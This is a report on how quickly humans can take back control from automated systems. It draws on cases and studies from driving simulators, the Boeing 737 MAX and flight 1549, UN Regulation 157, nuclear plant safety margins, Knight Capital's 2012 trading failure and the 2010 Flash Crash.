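The fall in correct answers beyond 16 seconds' notice could mean that too much notice is harmful, which would support the inverted U that Liang and colleagues proposed. It could also reflect how long before the exit people took over. Participants with 60 seconds' notice took over about 33 seconds before the exit, and those with 16 seconds' notice did so about 5 seconds before it. In Tan and Zhang's statistical model, each additional second remaining before the exit goes with a score about 0.56 points lower. Over 28 seconds that comes to 16 points, almost the whole difference in scores. Some questions may have been easier close to the exit, where it was clearer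 what the other cars were going to do. Each length of notice also seems to have had its own road scene, so the unusually high score at 16 seconds may partly reflect easier questions.

Tan and Zhang recommend giving drivers 16 to 30 seconds' notice, or 25 to 30 seconds if drivers' own ratings of readiness, workload and trust are also considered. The evidence is better for the lower limit than for the upper one. Tan and Zhang also found that some people took over before they understood the situation well, even though they had time left, which again suggests that drivers are poor judges of their own readiness.

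### When the car stops weaving

Stabilisation time is easier to measure than awareness. The figure of 35 to 40 seconds in Venturer's review comes from the 2014 experiment by Merat and colleagues, who analysed data from 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes, so drivers could learn to expect it. In another, it switched off when a driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds or more.

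For about 10 seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections and the car's position in the lane varied little. The corrections and the variation then increased sharply, and settled after 35 to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues interpret the first 10 seconds as a delay before drivers really resumed control, so a steady lane position just after a takeover can mean that the driver is doing little. Drivers kept their lane better and had a steadier gaze when the switch-off was predictable.

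The experiment had no group that drove by hand throughout, so it shows when the driving stopped changing, not when it became as good as it would have been without automation. All the participants had already taken part in two studies of automation in the same simulator, so people new to an automated car might need longer.

Other researchers have found quite different times. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined data from two experiments on simulated city roads. Steering and speed settled within 8 to 10 seconds, but heart rate and skin conductance, a sweat-based measure of arousal, took longer. They also cite experiments by Kim and colleagues in which drivers said "stable" when they felt fully capable of driving. The average times were 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. In another study they cite, about a quarter of drivers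 spent more than 10 seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes after taking over.

These figures differ partly because the studies used different roads and speeds, and partly because researchers have no common test for when a driver has settled down. The 40 seconds that Merat and colleagues measured is therefore best treated as one result for motorway driving, not as a constant. A driver who has steadied the car has not necessarily understood the traffic. Keeping in lane needs little more than a view of the road ahead, so she may manage it before she knows what is behind her.

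### After sleep

The drivers in these experiments were awake, but someone who has just woken up also has to overcome sleep inertia, a period of grogginess and slow thinking. It is worst in the first minutes and usually wears off within about half an hour, though it can last longer in people who are short of sleep.

Wörle and colleagues (2020) tested drivers who had slept in an automated car. The first takeover request came 60 seconds before the car could no longer continue, and further requests followed at 15, 11 and 7 seconds before an emergency stop. Tan and Zhang list takeover times of 3.3 to 50.4 seconds for this experiment, with a mean of 18.8. This mean is about seven times the average in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, but drivers often take longer when they have a minute to respond, so sleep may account for only part of the difference.

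A minute's notice therefore seems to be enough for most people to wake up and take the wheel. But sleep inertia can last many times longer than that, so a driver who has just woken may have impaired judgement for the next several miles. Notice long enough to cover that whole period would require predicting the end of the automated stretch half an hour ahead.

### Whether situation awareness explains anything

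Some researchers doubt that situation awareness is a useful concept. The psychologist John Flach warned in the 1990s that it invites circular explanations, in which an operator acted wrongly because he had lost situation awareness, and we know he had lost it because he acted wrongly. Saying that the crew of flight 447 lost situation awareness describes their state but does not explain why they ignored the stall warning.

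Researchers usually avoid this circularity by measuring awareness separately from what people then do. The most widely used method is to freeze a simulation and ask participants about the situation, as Tan and Zhang did and as the video experiment did in a modified form. Critics object that this tests memory. People start forgetting where the cars were while they are still answering, and they may have used information that they can't report.

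Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) tested this in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*. They showed 32 people videos of the same kind as before, some of which ended with a stationary car directly ahead. Participants first chose whether to steer left, steer right, only brake or do nothing, and then rebuilt the scene. Those who counted and positioned the cars more accurately did not make better choices. In the scenes where steering right was correct, 31% of the correct choices came from people who then left out the car that was blocking the left lane. Lu, Happee and de Winter call this a disconnect between awareness and decisions.

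The disconnect may be smaller than it looks. To steer right, a driver needs to know that the right lane is free, and in 94% of those correct choices, participants had left that space empty in their reconstruction. They may never have checked the left lane, or may have forgotten it in the seconds between choosing and reconstructing the scene. People who judged the cars' relative speeds more accurately did choose correctly more often, with a correlation of 0.43. In the earlier experiment, relative speed was the part of the scene people took longest to grasp.

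The memory objection applies less to the latent-hazard experiments, because drivers only have to look at the right place at the right time. As in the freeze tests, drivers with only a few seconds miss things that drivers with more time notice, so the delay is unlikely to be an artefact of asking questions.

"Regaining situation awareness" covers several processes that take different amounts of time. A driver can know after 3 seconds which lanes are occupied and still be unsure after 20 whether the van behind is gaining. How long she needs depends on the decision she has to make. Braking in her own lane takes less knowledge than moving into the next one, so an awareness recovery time means little unless it is reported with the action the driver must be able to take safely.

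## The reaction times that safety rules assume

How long people need to understand a situation depends on what they then have to do. Engineers and regulators still have to choose a number, so they can decide whether a person can deal with a failure or the machine must. When Boeing certified the 737 MAX, it counted on pilots to respond within about four seconds. A United Nations rule for cars that drive themselves on motorways gives the driver at least ten seconds. Designers of nuclear power stations often allow operators thirty minutes.

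### Four seconds: the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push its nose up. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the measured angle of attack was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS turned the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to lower the nose. A single faulty sensor could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches.

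The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in the investigations of both crashes, and its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what the crews faced, drawing on the preliminary accident reports. On 29 October 2018, as Lion Air flight 610 raised its nose to take off from Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. His airspeed and altitude displays disagreed with the first officer's, and the crew asked a controller how high they were. When they retracted the flaps, the stabiliser moved nose-down by itself for ten seconds. They corrected it, and five seconds later it moved again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times. The pilots countered it each time, but not fully the last few times,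 and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

These pilots easily found the right switch and used it repeatedly. But they never worked out that they should cut the power to the stabiliser motor, a step in the procedure for a runaway stabiliser (one that moves without a command). Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. The aircraft trimmed itself nose-down several times before they understood what was happening, and the captain then cut power to the stabiliser trim with two cutout switches. He switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, and he cut it again. They finished the flight by turning the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

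Before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, the FAA had ordered flight manual changes that explained the symptoms and stressed the cutout switches. The captain partly corrected the first automatic movement by MCAS about three seconds after it ended and fully countered the second. The first officer called for the cutout switches about 35 seconds after the first movement began, according to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report. But the stabiliser was still too far nose-down when the crew cut its power, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before the crash, the flight recorder registered two short nose-up commands, which suggests that the crew had restored the power. MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds later. All 157 people on board died.

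### How the assumption got into the design

Aircraft manufacturers grade each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the grade determines how much protection the design needs. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing graded an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement easily and counter it at once. That grade allowed Boeing to make MCAS depend on one sensor at a time.

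Boeing told the NTSB that it made the same assumptions about pilots for MCAS as for flight controls on all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them. Under the guidance that the NTSB quotes, pilots are expected to take "immediate action", with no time given in seconds. The four-second figure comes from Boeing's internal documents and is usually explained as one second to recognise the failure and three to react.

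To test the grading, Boeing had pilots fly a simulator in which the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it. They could see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier and watch the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the column did not shake and the speed and altitude displays did not disagree. The simulator pilots had one problem to solve, while the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had several at once and no indication of which came first. The NTSB compared the accident crews' position with that of the crew of flight 447, whose fault messages did not lead them to the right procedure.

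In September 2020, the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published a report on the 737 MAX that drew on Boeing's internal documents. Boeing had recorded a typical reaction time of about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test one pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. The pilot judged the result catastrophic because it was no longer possible to keep the aircraft from flying too fast. The report listed this result among the information that Boeing had withheld from the FAA, its customers and pilots.

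MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees each time. The stabiliser would be about 1.1 degrees out of position if a pilot took four seconds to respond, and the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took ten. As with drivers, the slow responses matter most, and one of Boeing's own test pilots had responded slowly. An airline crew with a shaking control column and no advance warning would presumably be slower still.

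The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately allowed for the effect of several alerts at once. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and what these crews experienced. The board's seven recommendations to the FAA included re-examining every large airliner for which the manufacturer had assumed an immediate and correct response, developing proper methods for testing such assumptions, and requiring displays that show pilots which action to take first. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had found in 2002 that no satisfactory method existed for assessing human error in a design.

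### What certification requires now

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020 after Boeing changed MCAS. The software now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It moves the stabiliser only once for each episode of high angle of attack, and only so far that the pilots can still hold the nose up with the column alone. These changes make the pilots' reaction time matter much less. Pilots also have to practise handling the failure in a simulator.

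A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the act, the FAA must require safety assessments that consider "realistic pilot response times", but the act doesn't set a number of seconds. It also bars the FAA from certifying new large airliners after 2022 unless they have an alerting system that helps the crew decide what to do first. Congress later exempted two further versions of the 737 MAX in return for other safety features. In 2024 the FAA rewrote its general rules on safety assessments.

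Manufacturers may still count on pilots to correct some failures, so the safety rules depend on which pilot responses the FAA accepts as realistic. The simulator experiments with surprised pilots suggest that this can't be determined by testing pilots who know which failure is coming.

### Thirty-five seconds over New York

The NTSB had faced the same difficulty ten years earlier. On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of Canada geese shortly after takeoff from New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. Investigators wanted to know whether he could have reached a runway.

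Investigators took pilots to an Airbus simulator in Toulouse, briefed them fully on the manoeuvre and started each run just before the engines failed. According to the NTSB's accident report, the pilots turned immediately towards LaGuardia or Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, in 15 usable runs, and eight of these ended in a successful landing. Five of seven attempts succeeded on one LaGuardia runway and two of six on the other.

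No real crew could have turned immediately, because they would first have had to recognise the damage from the birds and decide where to go. The investigators allowed 35 seconds for this and had a pilot try again for the runway that had been reached in five of seven attempts without the delay, but he did not reach it.

The report doesn't explain why the allowance was 35 seconds and not 25 or 45, and one run is very little evidence. But the flight data make the result plausible. The aircraft fell from a peak of about 3,060 feet to about 1,650 feet in 40 seconds. Later calculations suggest that LaGuardia remained within reach for about 16 seconds after the bird strike. Almost half of the briefed pilots failed even without a delay, and the NTSB concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival.

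Sullenberger's own explanation was that returning to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice", because an aircraft that fell short of the runway would have had nowhere else to go. He told the investigators that by the time he had stabilised the aircraft and analysed the situation, the airport was out of reach.

Other assumptions about time and skill also failed on flight 1549. Airbus designed its checklist for losing both engines for use above 20,000 feet, where crews have many minutes, and it includes 30-second waits between restart attempts. The crew never got past the first of its three parts. The first officer's recent training helped them get that far quickly, because he knew where to find the checklist. Certification also assumed that an A320 would touch the water at a very shallow angle. In the simulator, pilots who knew the target angle missed it in 11 of 12 attempts. Only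 an Airbus test pilot, using an unusual technique, achieved it.

### Ten seconds on the motorway

The main international rule for cars is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without further input from the driver. The car may drive itself only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The speed limit for these systems was 60 km/h when the regulation entered into force in January 2021, and has been 130 km/h since January 2023. The United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to the regulation.

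The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. The car must issue one early enough before an event it knows about in advance, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit. For an event it could not know about in advance, such as roadworks or a lost load, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event. It must also issue one immediately if it detects a fault that affects its ability to drive.

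| Time after the transition demand | What the car does if the driver does not respond |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | It warns the driver, switches off films and other distractions on its built-in screens, and keeps driving. It may slow down. |
| 4 seconds at the latest | It makes the warning stronger. |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | It starts a minimum risk manoeuvre: it turns on the hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. |
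| At the end | It stands still until somebody drives it manually. The driver can't use the system again until after restarting the engine. |

The car must therefore wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop itself. For events known in advance, it must be able to come to a standstill before it reaches them, even if the driver does nothing. A car travelling at v metres per second covers 10v metres in ten seconds and then needs v²/(2 × 4) metres to stop at the maximum normal braking rate, so the demand has to come at least the sum of those distances before the event.

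| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m | 17 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

A driver leaving the motorway at 130 km/h would get at least about 19 seconds' notice before the exit, and more if the car brakes gently. This is within the 16 to 30 seconds that Tan and Zhang recommended. The car cannot plan such notice for an obstacle like a lorry tyre round the next bend, so it has to brake or steer clear by itself while it waits for the driver.

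The manufacturer must also make sure that someone is there to answer the demand. The car must check that the driver is in the seat and belted, and it may treat the driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning and, within 15 seconds, issues a transition demand. These checks should catch most sleeping drivers, but a driver can blink and move their head without paying attention to the road.

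In the lognormal illustration of takeover times, about one driver in a hundred had still not touched the wheel or pedals after ten seconds. Regulation 157 deals fairly well with such slow drivers, because their cars would stop. It does less about drivers who take over too quickly. During a transition demand, the system switches off once the driver is holding the wheel and the car has confirmed that he or she is paying attention. A driver could meet both conditions within three seconds, long before people in the video experiments could judge whether surrounding cars were gaining on them. The car may then gradually reduce its steering support, and emergency functions such as automatic braking remain available, but no other system may take over the continuous driving.

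Stopping can also be dangerous. If the car can't change lanes, it stops in its own lane, which is reasonable in a traffic jam but dangerous on an open motorway at night. After a severe failure, such as the loss of the brakes or the power supply, the car may begin to stop immediately. The regulation allows for the possibility that the car can no longer meet all the requirements, so the driver may have much less than ten seconds.

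### Few cars left to buy

By the end of 2026, carmakers had largely stopped selling cars with conditional automation, which the industry calls Level 3, in Europe. In February, only the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS offered it, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW's system worked up to 60 km/h and Mercedes's up to 95 km/h. BMW dropped its system when it updated the 7 Series, and Mercedes shelved its own with the new S-Class, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Cars already sold with these systems can presumably still use them.

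Mercedes also holds a permit for its Level 3 system in California, which isn't bound by the UN rule. The permit covers certain motorways in daylight and good weather at up to 40 mph, according to World Journal's *時速85英里 12月起賓士擴大放雙手自駕 駕駛須負全責*. China has its own approval process. Volkswagen has begun tests in Hefei and aims to deliver cars there in 2027, according to Lambert (2026), *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.

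The manufacturers gave commercial reasons for the retreat. BMW had charged 6,000 euros for a function that worked only in slow traffic on approved stretches of German motorway. Part of that cost comes from the ten seconds allowed for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car has to keep driving and then stop safely, so its steering and brakes must still work after any single fault. Mercedes therefore duplicated the steering, brakes, power supply and some of the sensors, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said that not every customer was willing to pay for the extra sensors and safety architecture.

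BMW now offers a cheaper assistant that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, provided they watch the road and can step in at any moment. Mercedes has made a similar move, winning German approval in November 2026 for assisted driving from door to door, according to CNA's *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving* (2026). These are Level 2 systems, in which the driver is responsible throughout. Buyers get automation on more roads and at higher speeds, but they are no longer promised ten seconds to take over.

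### Half a second before the lane ends

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, tested how much warning Level 2 cars give in practice. They drove two cars from different manufacturers on a closed track in Chengdu, through bends at up to 120 km/h and towards stationary obstacles. The drivers were experienced, alert and fully briefed.

Neither car issued a takeover request during the tests. When a car drifted out of its lane, it gave a lane-departure warning only 0.47 to 0.79 seconds before crossing the line. Lane-keeping switched off at the moment of the warning. The average driver in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues needed more than three times as long just to begin steering or braking.

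The cars also missed obstacles. Neither recognised an overturned vehicle, and one failed to detect an ordinary stationary car at 60 km/h. The test scenarios came from real accidents. In one accident in October 2022, a car entered a motorway exit at 111 km/h, and its steering assistance switched off without warning 2.4 seconds before it hit the guardrail. The driver began to brake and steer 0.75 seconds before the impact.

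Li and colleagues conclude that a driver needs at least 4.12 seconds' warning for an obstacle and 1.87 seconds for a bend, but both figures are weak. They got 4.12 by adding the average reaction time from the literature, 2.72 seconds, to 1.40 seconds, which is how long before a collision their own drivers took over. Because 2.72 seconds is an average, roughly half of all drivers would need longer. They got 1.87 by adding the same 1.40 seconds to the shortest warning they had observed, 0.47 seconds, but the warning a car happened to give doesn't show how much warning a driver needs.

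None of this breaks Regulation 157, which doesn't apply to cars of this kind. The short warnings are consistent with the idea that the driver is already watching the road. But drivers who take their hands off the wheel for half an hour at a time may not be watching closely, as Bainbridge would have expected.

### Thirty minutes in a nuclear control room

A nuclear reactor can end its chain reaction within seconds by dropping its control rods, but the fuel still produces 6 or 7% of its full-power heat at first and will melt if nothing cools it. Operators or automatic systems have to keep water flowing for a long time afterwards.

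Designers therefore ask how soon they can rely on the operators. The German safety standard KTA 3501 calls for enough automatic protection that operators don't need to take protective action in the first 30 minutes. In the safety analysis for the EPR, a reactor developed by French and German companies, the designers "credited" (relied on) no action from the control room for 30 minutes and none elsewhere in the plant for an hour. Until then, automatic systems must detect the fault, shut down the reactor and start the emergency cooling. Operators may act sooner, but the plant must be safe if they don't.

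The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 allows roughly 5 to 20 minutes for diagnosis, with more time for rarer and more serious types of accident. It then adds time for each switch or valve that operators have to move. Actions outside the control room get more time because someone has to walk there.

Thirty minutes is a convention, but human reliability experts have tried to explain why it might be reasonable. In the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann estimated how likely a control-room team is to have not yet diagnosed an abnormal event after a given time.

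| Time since the first clear signs | Estimated chance that the team has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 (certain) |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |

The numbers are round because they are expert judgements, since nobody had seen enough accidents to measure such rates, but they are still useful for comparing the industries. By these estimates, even trained operators with procedures and colleagues would almost never have diagnosed an unfamiliar accident in the few seconds that aircraft certification allowed for a runaway stabiliser. The comparison is a little unfair to Boeing, because a moving trim wheel is much easier to interpret than a control room full of alarms, at least when nothing else is wrong.

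### Time required and time available

A plant can't always rely on automatic protection for the whole half hour, because modern protection systems run on software and the same error in several copies could disable them all at once. NRC staff guidance from 2007 called for a separate automatic backup if operators would otherwise have to act within 30 minutes. An appendix to the human factors chapter of the NRC's Standard Review Plan, the manual its reviewers follow, later described how a plant can show that its operators are quick enough.

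The plant's engineers first calculate the time available. They simulate the accident with nobody intervening and find when the plant would exceed a safety limit, such as the maximum temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel. Then they estimate the time required, from the first alarm to the completed action. They break the task into steps and time them using interviews with operators, mock-ups of the controls, computer models or the American standard. They check this estimate by a separate method, and then licensed crews carry out the task in a full-scale simulator. In later years, the plant has to keep checking that its crews can still do it in time.

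In an invented example, the simulation gives 40 minutes until a cooling tank runs dry. The crews in the simulator take between 11 and 18 minutes to notice the problem, find the right procedure, and start a second pump. The engineers take the slowest crew and add 6 minutes for things that the simulator left out:

time required = 18 + 6 = 24 minutes

margin = 40 − 24 = 16 minutes

If the tank ran dry after 20 minutes, the margin would be −4 minutes, and the plant would need an automatic pump. This is the inequality from the beginning of the report, but here somebody has to demonstrate both sides of it before the plant gets its licence. Boeing's four seconds were an estimate of the time required under easier conditions than the real ones.

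For actions during a fire, the NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions in Response to Fire* (2007) also calls for a time margin, because a demonstration under normal conditions can't reproduce smoke, blocked routes, failing radios or differences between operators.

### When operators were slow, and when they were quick

Older safety analyses for some reactors commonly assumed that operators would stop the leak from a broken steam generator tube within 30 minutes. Such a break lets radioactive water from the reactor leak into the steam system, and operators have to lower the reactor's pressure to stop it. When a tube broke at the Ginna plant in New York State in January 1982, the operators took much longer, and American plant owners afterwards reworked the analysis with times that crews could achieve.

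The opposite failure occurred at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and water escaped from the reactor. The emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes, as designed. A few minutes into the accident, the operators cut the flow sharply because an instrument showed a high water level and their training had taught them to fear overfilling the system. Nobody closed off the leak for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

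The automatic protection had covered the first minutes, but the operators undid it. Allowing for slow operators could not have prevented this, because these operators acted well before they understood the situation. Plants responded by rewriting emergency procedures around symptoms, so that a crew can keep the core cooled without first identifying the accident. The crews who lost their airspeed readings and held the nose steady had likewise responded without first identifying the fault.

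### Assumed times and what happened

| Rule or case | Assumed time | Evidence | If the person is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX as first certified | "Immediate" action, about 4 seconds in Boeing's documents | Simulator tests without the accompanying alerts; one test pilot took over 10 seconds; two crashes | The stabiliser moves further and the aircraft may become uncontrollable |
| Simulations of flight 1549 | 35 seconds to recognise the failure and decide | The NTSB's allowance, tested in one run, which failed; 8 of 15 immediate turns succeeded | No runway is within reach and the crew must land elsewhere |
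| UN Regulation 157 | At least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop | Most drivers in experiments respond sooner, but may not yet understand the traffic | The car brakes to a standstill, possibly in its lane |
| Level 2 cars tested by Li and colleagues | None, because the driver must always be ready | Lane-departure warnings 0.47 to 0.79 seconds ahead, and no takeover requests | The car leaves its lane or hits the obstacle |
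| Nuclear plants | Often 30 minutes in the control room | Plant simulations and timed crews; slower response at Ginna | Automatic systems cover the assumed period, then the crew uses up the margin |

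## Knight Capital and the 2010 Flash Crash: people stepping into automated trading

Nuclear operators can take half an hour because automatic systems keep the reactor cool in the meantime. People have much less time in stock markets, where programs do much of the buying and selling and react to one another within thousandths of a second. A faulty program can lose a fortune before staff work out which one it is. Trading therefore runs at machine speed, meaning the operation changes significantly in less time than a person needs to understand it. Re-entry means taking over a whole running operation of this kind, instead of a single control. US regulators reconstructed two attempts at re-entry in detail.

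### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

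The fault was in a program that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. It split a large order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough. The program still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter that determined when Power Peg stopped, and nobody tested the function afterwards.

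In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that would start on 1 August. Orders for the scheme carried a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg on all eight of the program's servers, but a technician missed one, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. The program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

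Knight's staff could have found the fault before the market opened. From 8:01, some customers' orders for early trading caused an internal system to send e-mails that named the program and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of these e-mails before 9:30. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The first arrived 89 minutes before the open, and the incident itself lasted about half that long. But an employee reading one would have had to know what Power Peg was, nine years after Knight stopped using it, and might have found the word "disabled" reassuring.

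Senior staff quickly noticed large positions building up at the open in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. They had reached the first level of Endsley's situation awareness, perceiving the problem, but the second, understanding it, was much harder. The account collected positions from several sources, and staff couldn't quickly tell where these came from. The monitoring screen gave no alarms and didn't show the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, so some of its figures were wrong.

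Knight relied mainly on its technology staff to find the fault while the program kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse because those servers then ran Power Peg too. They presumably suspected the code because it was new, and undoing the latest change is a sensible first response to most software faults. The operators at Three Mile Island had also acted on a plausible but wrong explanation.

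Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on the unwanted shares. Spread over the incident, that is

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

or about $170,000 a second. This is only an average. The later minutes probably cost more because of the failed repair, and the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares.

Knight kept losing money for as long as the program stayed connected, whether or not anyone understood the fault. Someone who had cut the program off after five minutes, with no idea what was wrong, would have limited the loss to about $50 million at the average rate. Knight had no procedure for when staff should do this. The program also handled about 1% of all US share trading, so cutting it off would have left customers' orders unfilled, and an employee could reasonably have hesitated to do that without a diagnosis.

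An automatic limit would have stopped the orders without anyone having to decide. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the positions were building up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million per second. At that pace, the program would have passed the limit in the first second. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one of its trading groups.

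The SEC (2013) found that Knight had broken a rule on brokers' access to markets, which had required this kind of control since July 2011. It announced a $12 million penalty, in its first case under the rule. By then Knight had merged with another trading firm.

### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

Knight's staff were dealing with one firm's program, but in the Flash Crash two years earlier, many firms' programs together brought down prices while working more or less as designed. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

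Markets were already nervous about Greek government debt that day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article quoted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

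The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours, with people entering some of the orders by hand and other programs taking the price into account.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls by about 3% in four minutes. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly, start to sell contracts they bought earlier. |
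| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These firms trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, and add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically stops E-Mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise. |
| About 2:45 to 3:00 | Many individual shares and funds collapse and recover. |
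| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes while prices are rising fast. |

In the 14 seconds before the pause, the programs prompted each other to trade more. High-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts, mostly back and forth between the same firms, but these trades counted as volume, and the selling program set its pace at 9% of volume. They therefore added 2,430 contracts to its target for the next minute. By 2:45:28, buy orders in the market covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level.

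In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing such orders. People still dispute how much his orders mattered, but his role doesn't change the sequence of events above.

### What happened in five seconds

The Chicago exchange paused trading because its software detected that the next sales could set off a cascade of further price falls. During such a pause, traders can place and cancel orders, but the exchange doesn't match them.

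Five seconds is too short for a person to diagnose a market crash, since people in the video experiments needed longer than that just to count a handful of cars reliably. In that time a trader could have noticed that prices had stopped moving and perhaps pressed a key to send or cancel an order already prepared, but could not have checked the news from Greece or asked a colleague whether the data were faulty.

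The price rose after the pause, but not because the selling program had stopped. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in the six minutes or so after it, so its pace rose from about 2,700 contracts a minute to about 6,700.

Regulators found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five-second pause. While the exchange matched no orders, high-frequency traders couldn't pass contracts to one another, and new buy orders could collect without being filled immediately. The pause seems to have worked mainly by interrupting this trading. It may also have helped people who had spent the past few minutes deciding whether to buy, since they could act on a price that wasn't moving. The regulators suggest that such buyers had earlier been unable or unwilling to keep up.

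CME Group, which owns the exchange, said in its testimony that the E-Mini stopped falling at the pause while share prices continued to drop steeply. This comparison suggests the pause helped, but it comes from the company that designed the pause. The regulators report that the largest fund tracking the same index recovered shortly after the futures did, which could be because traders who buy in one market and sell in the other spread the recovery. With only one pause, nobody can be sure that prices wouldn't have started to recover at 2:45:30 without it.

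Individual shares took longer to recover, and people played a larger part in their recovery. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programs that paused when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the market before trading resumed. The staff had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, whether the exchanges would cancel some trades and leave them with unwanted shares, and whether their systems could cope. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. A number of firms switched to trading by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

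These pauses gave people time to think, but the rest of the market kept trading. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. Others sold for $100,000. Prices returned to normal by about 3:00, as staff finished checking their data and systems. That evening, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

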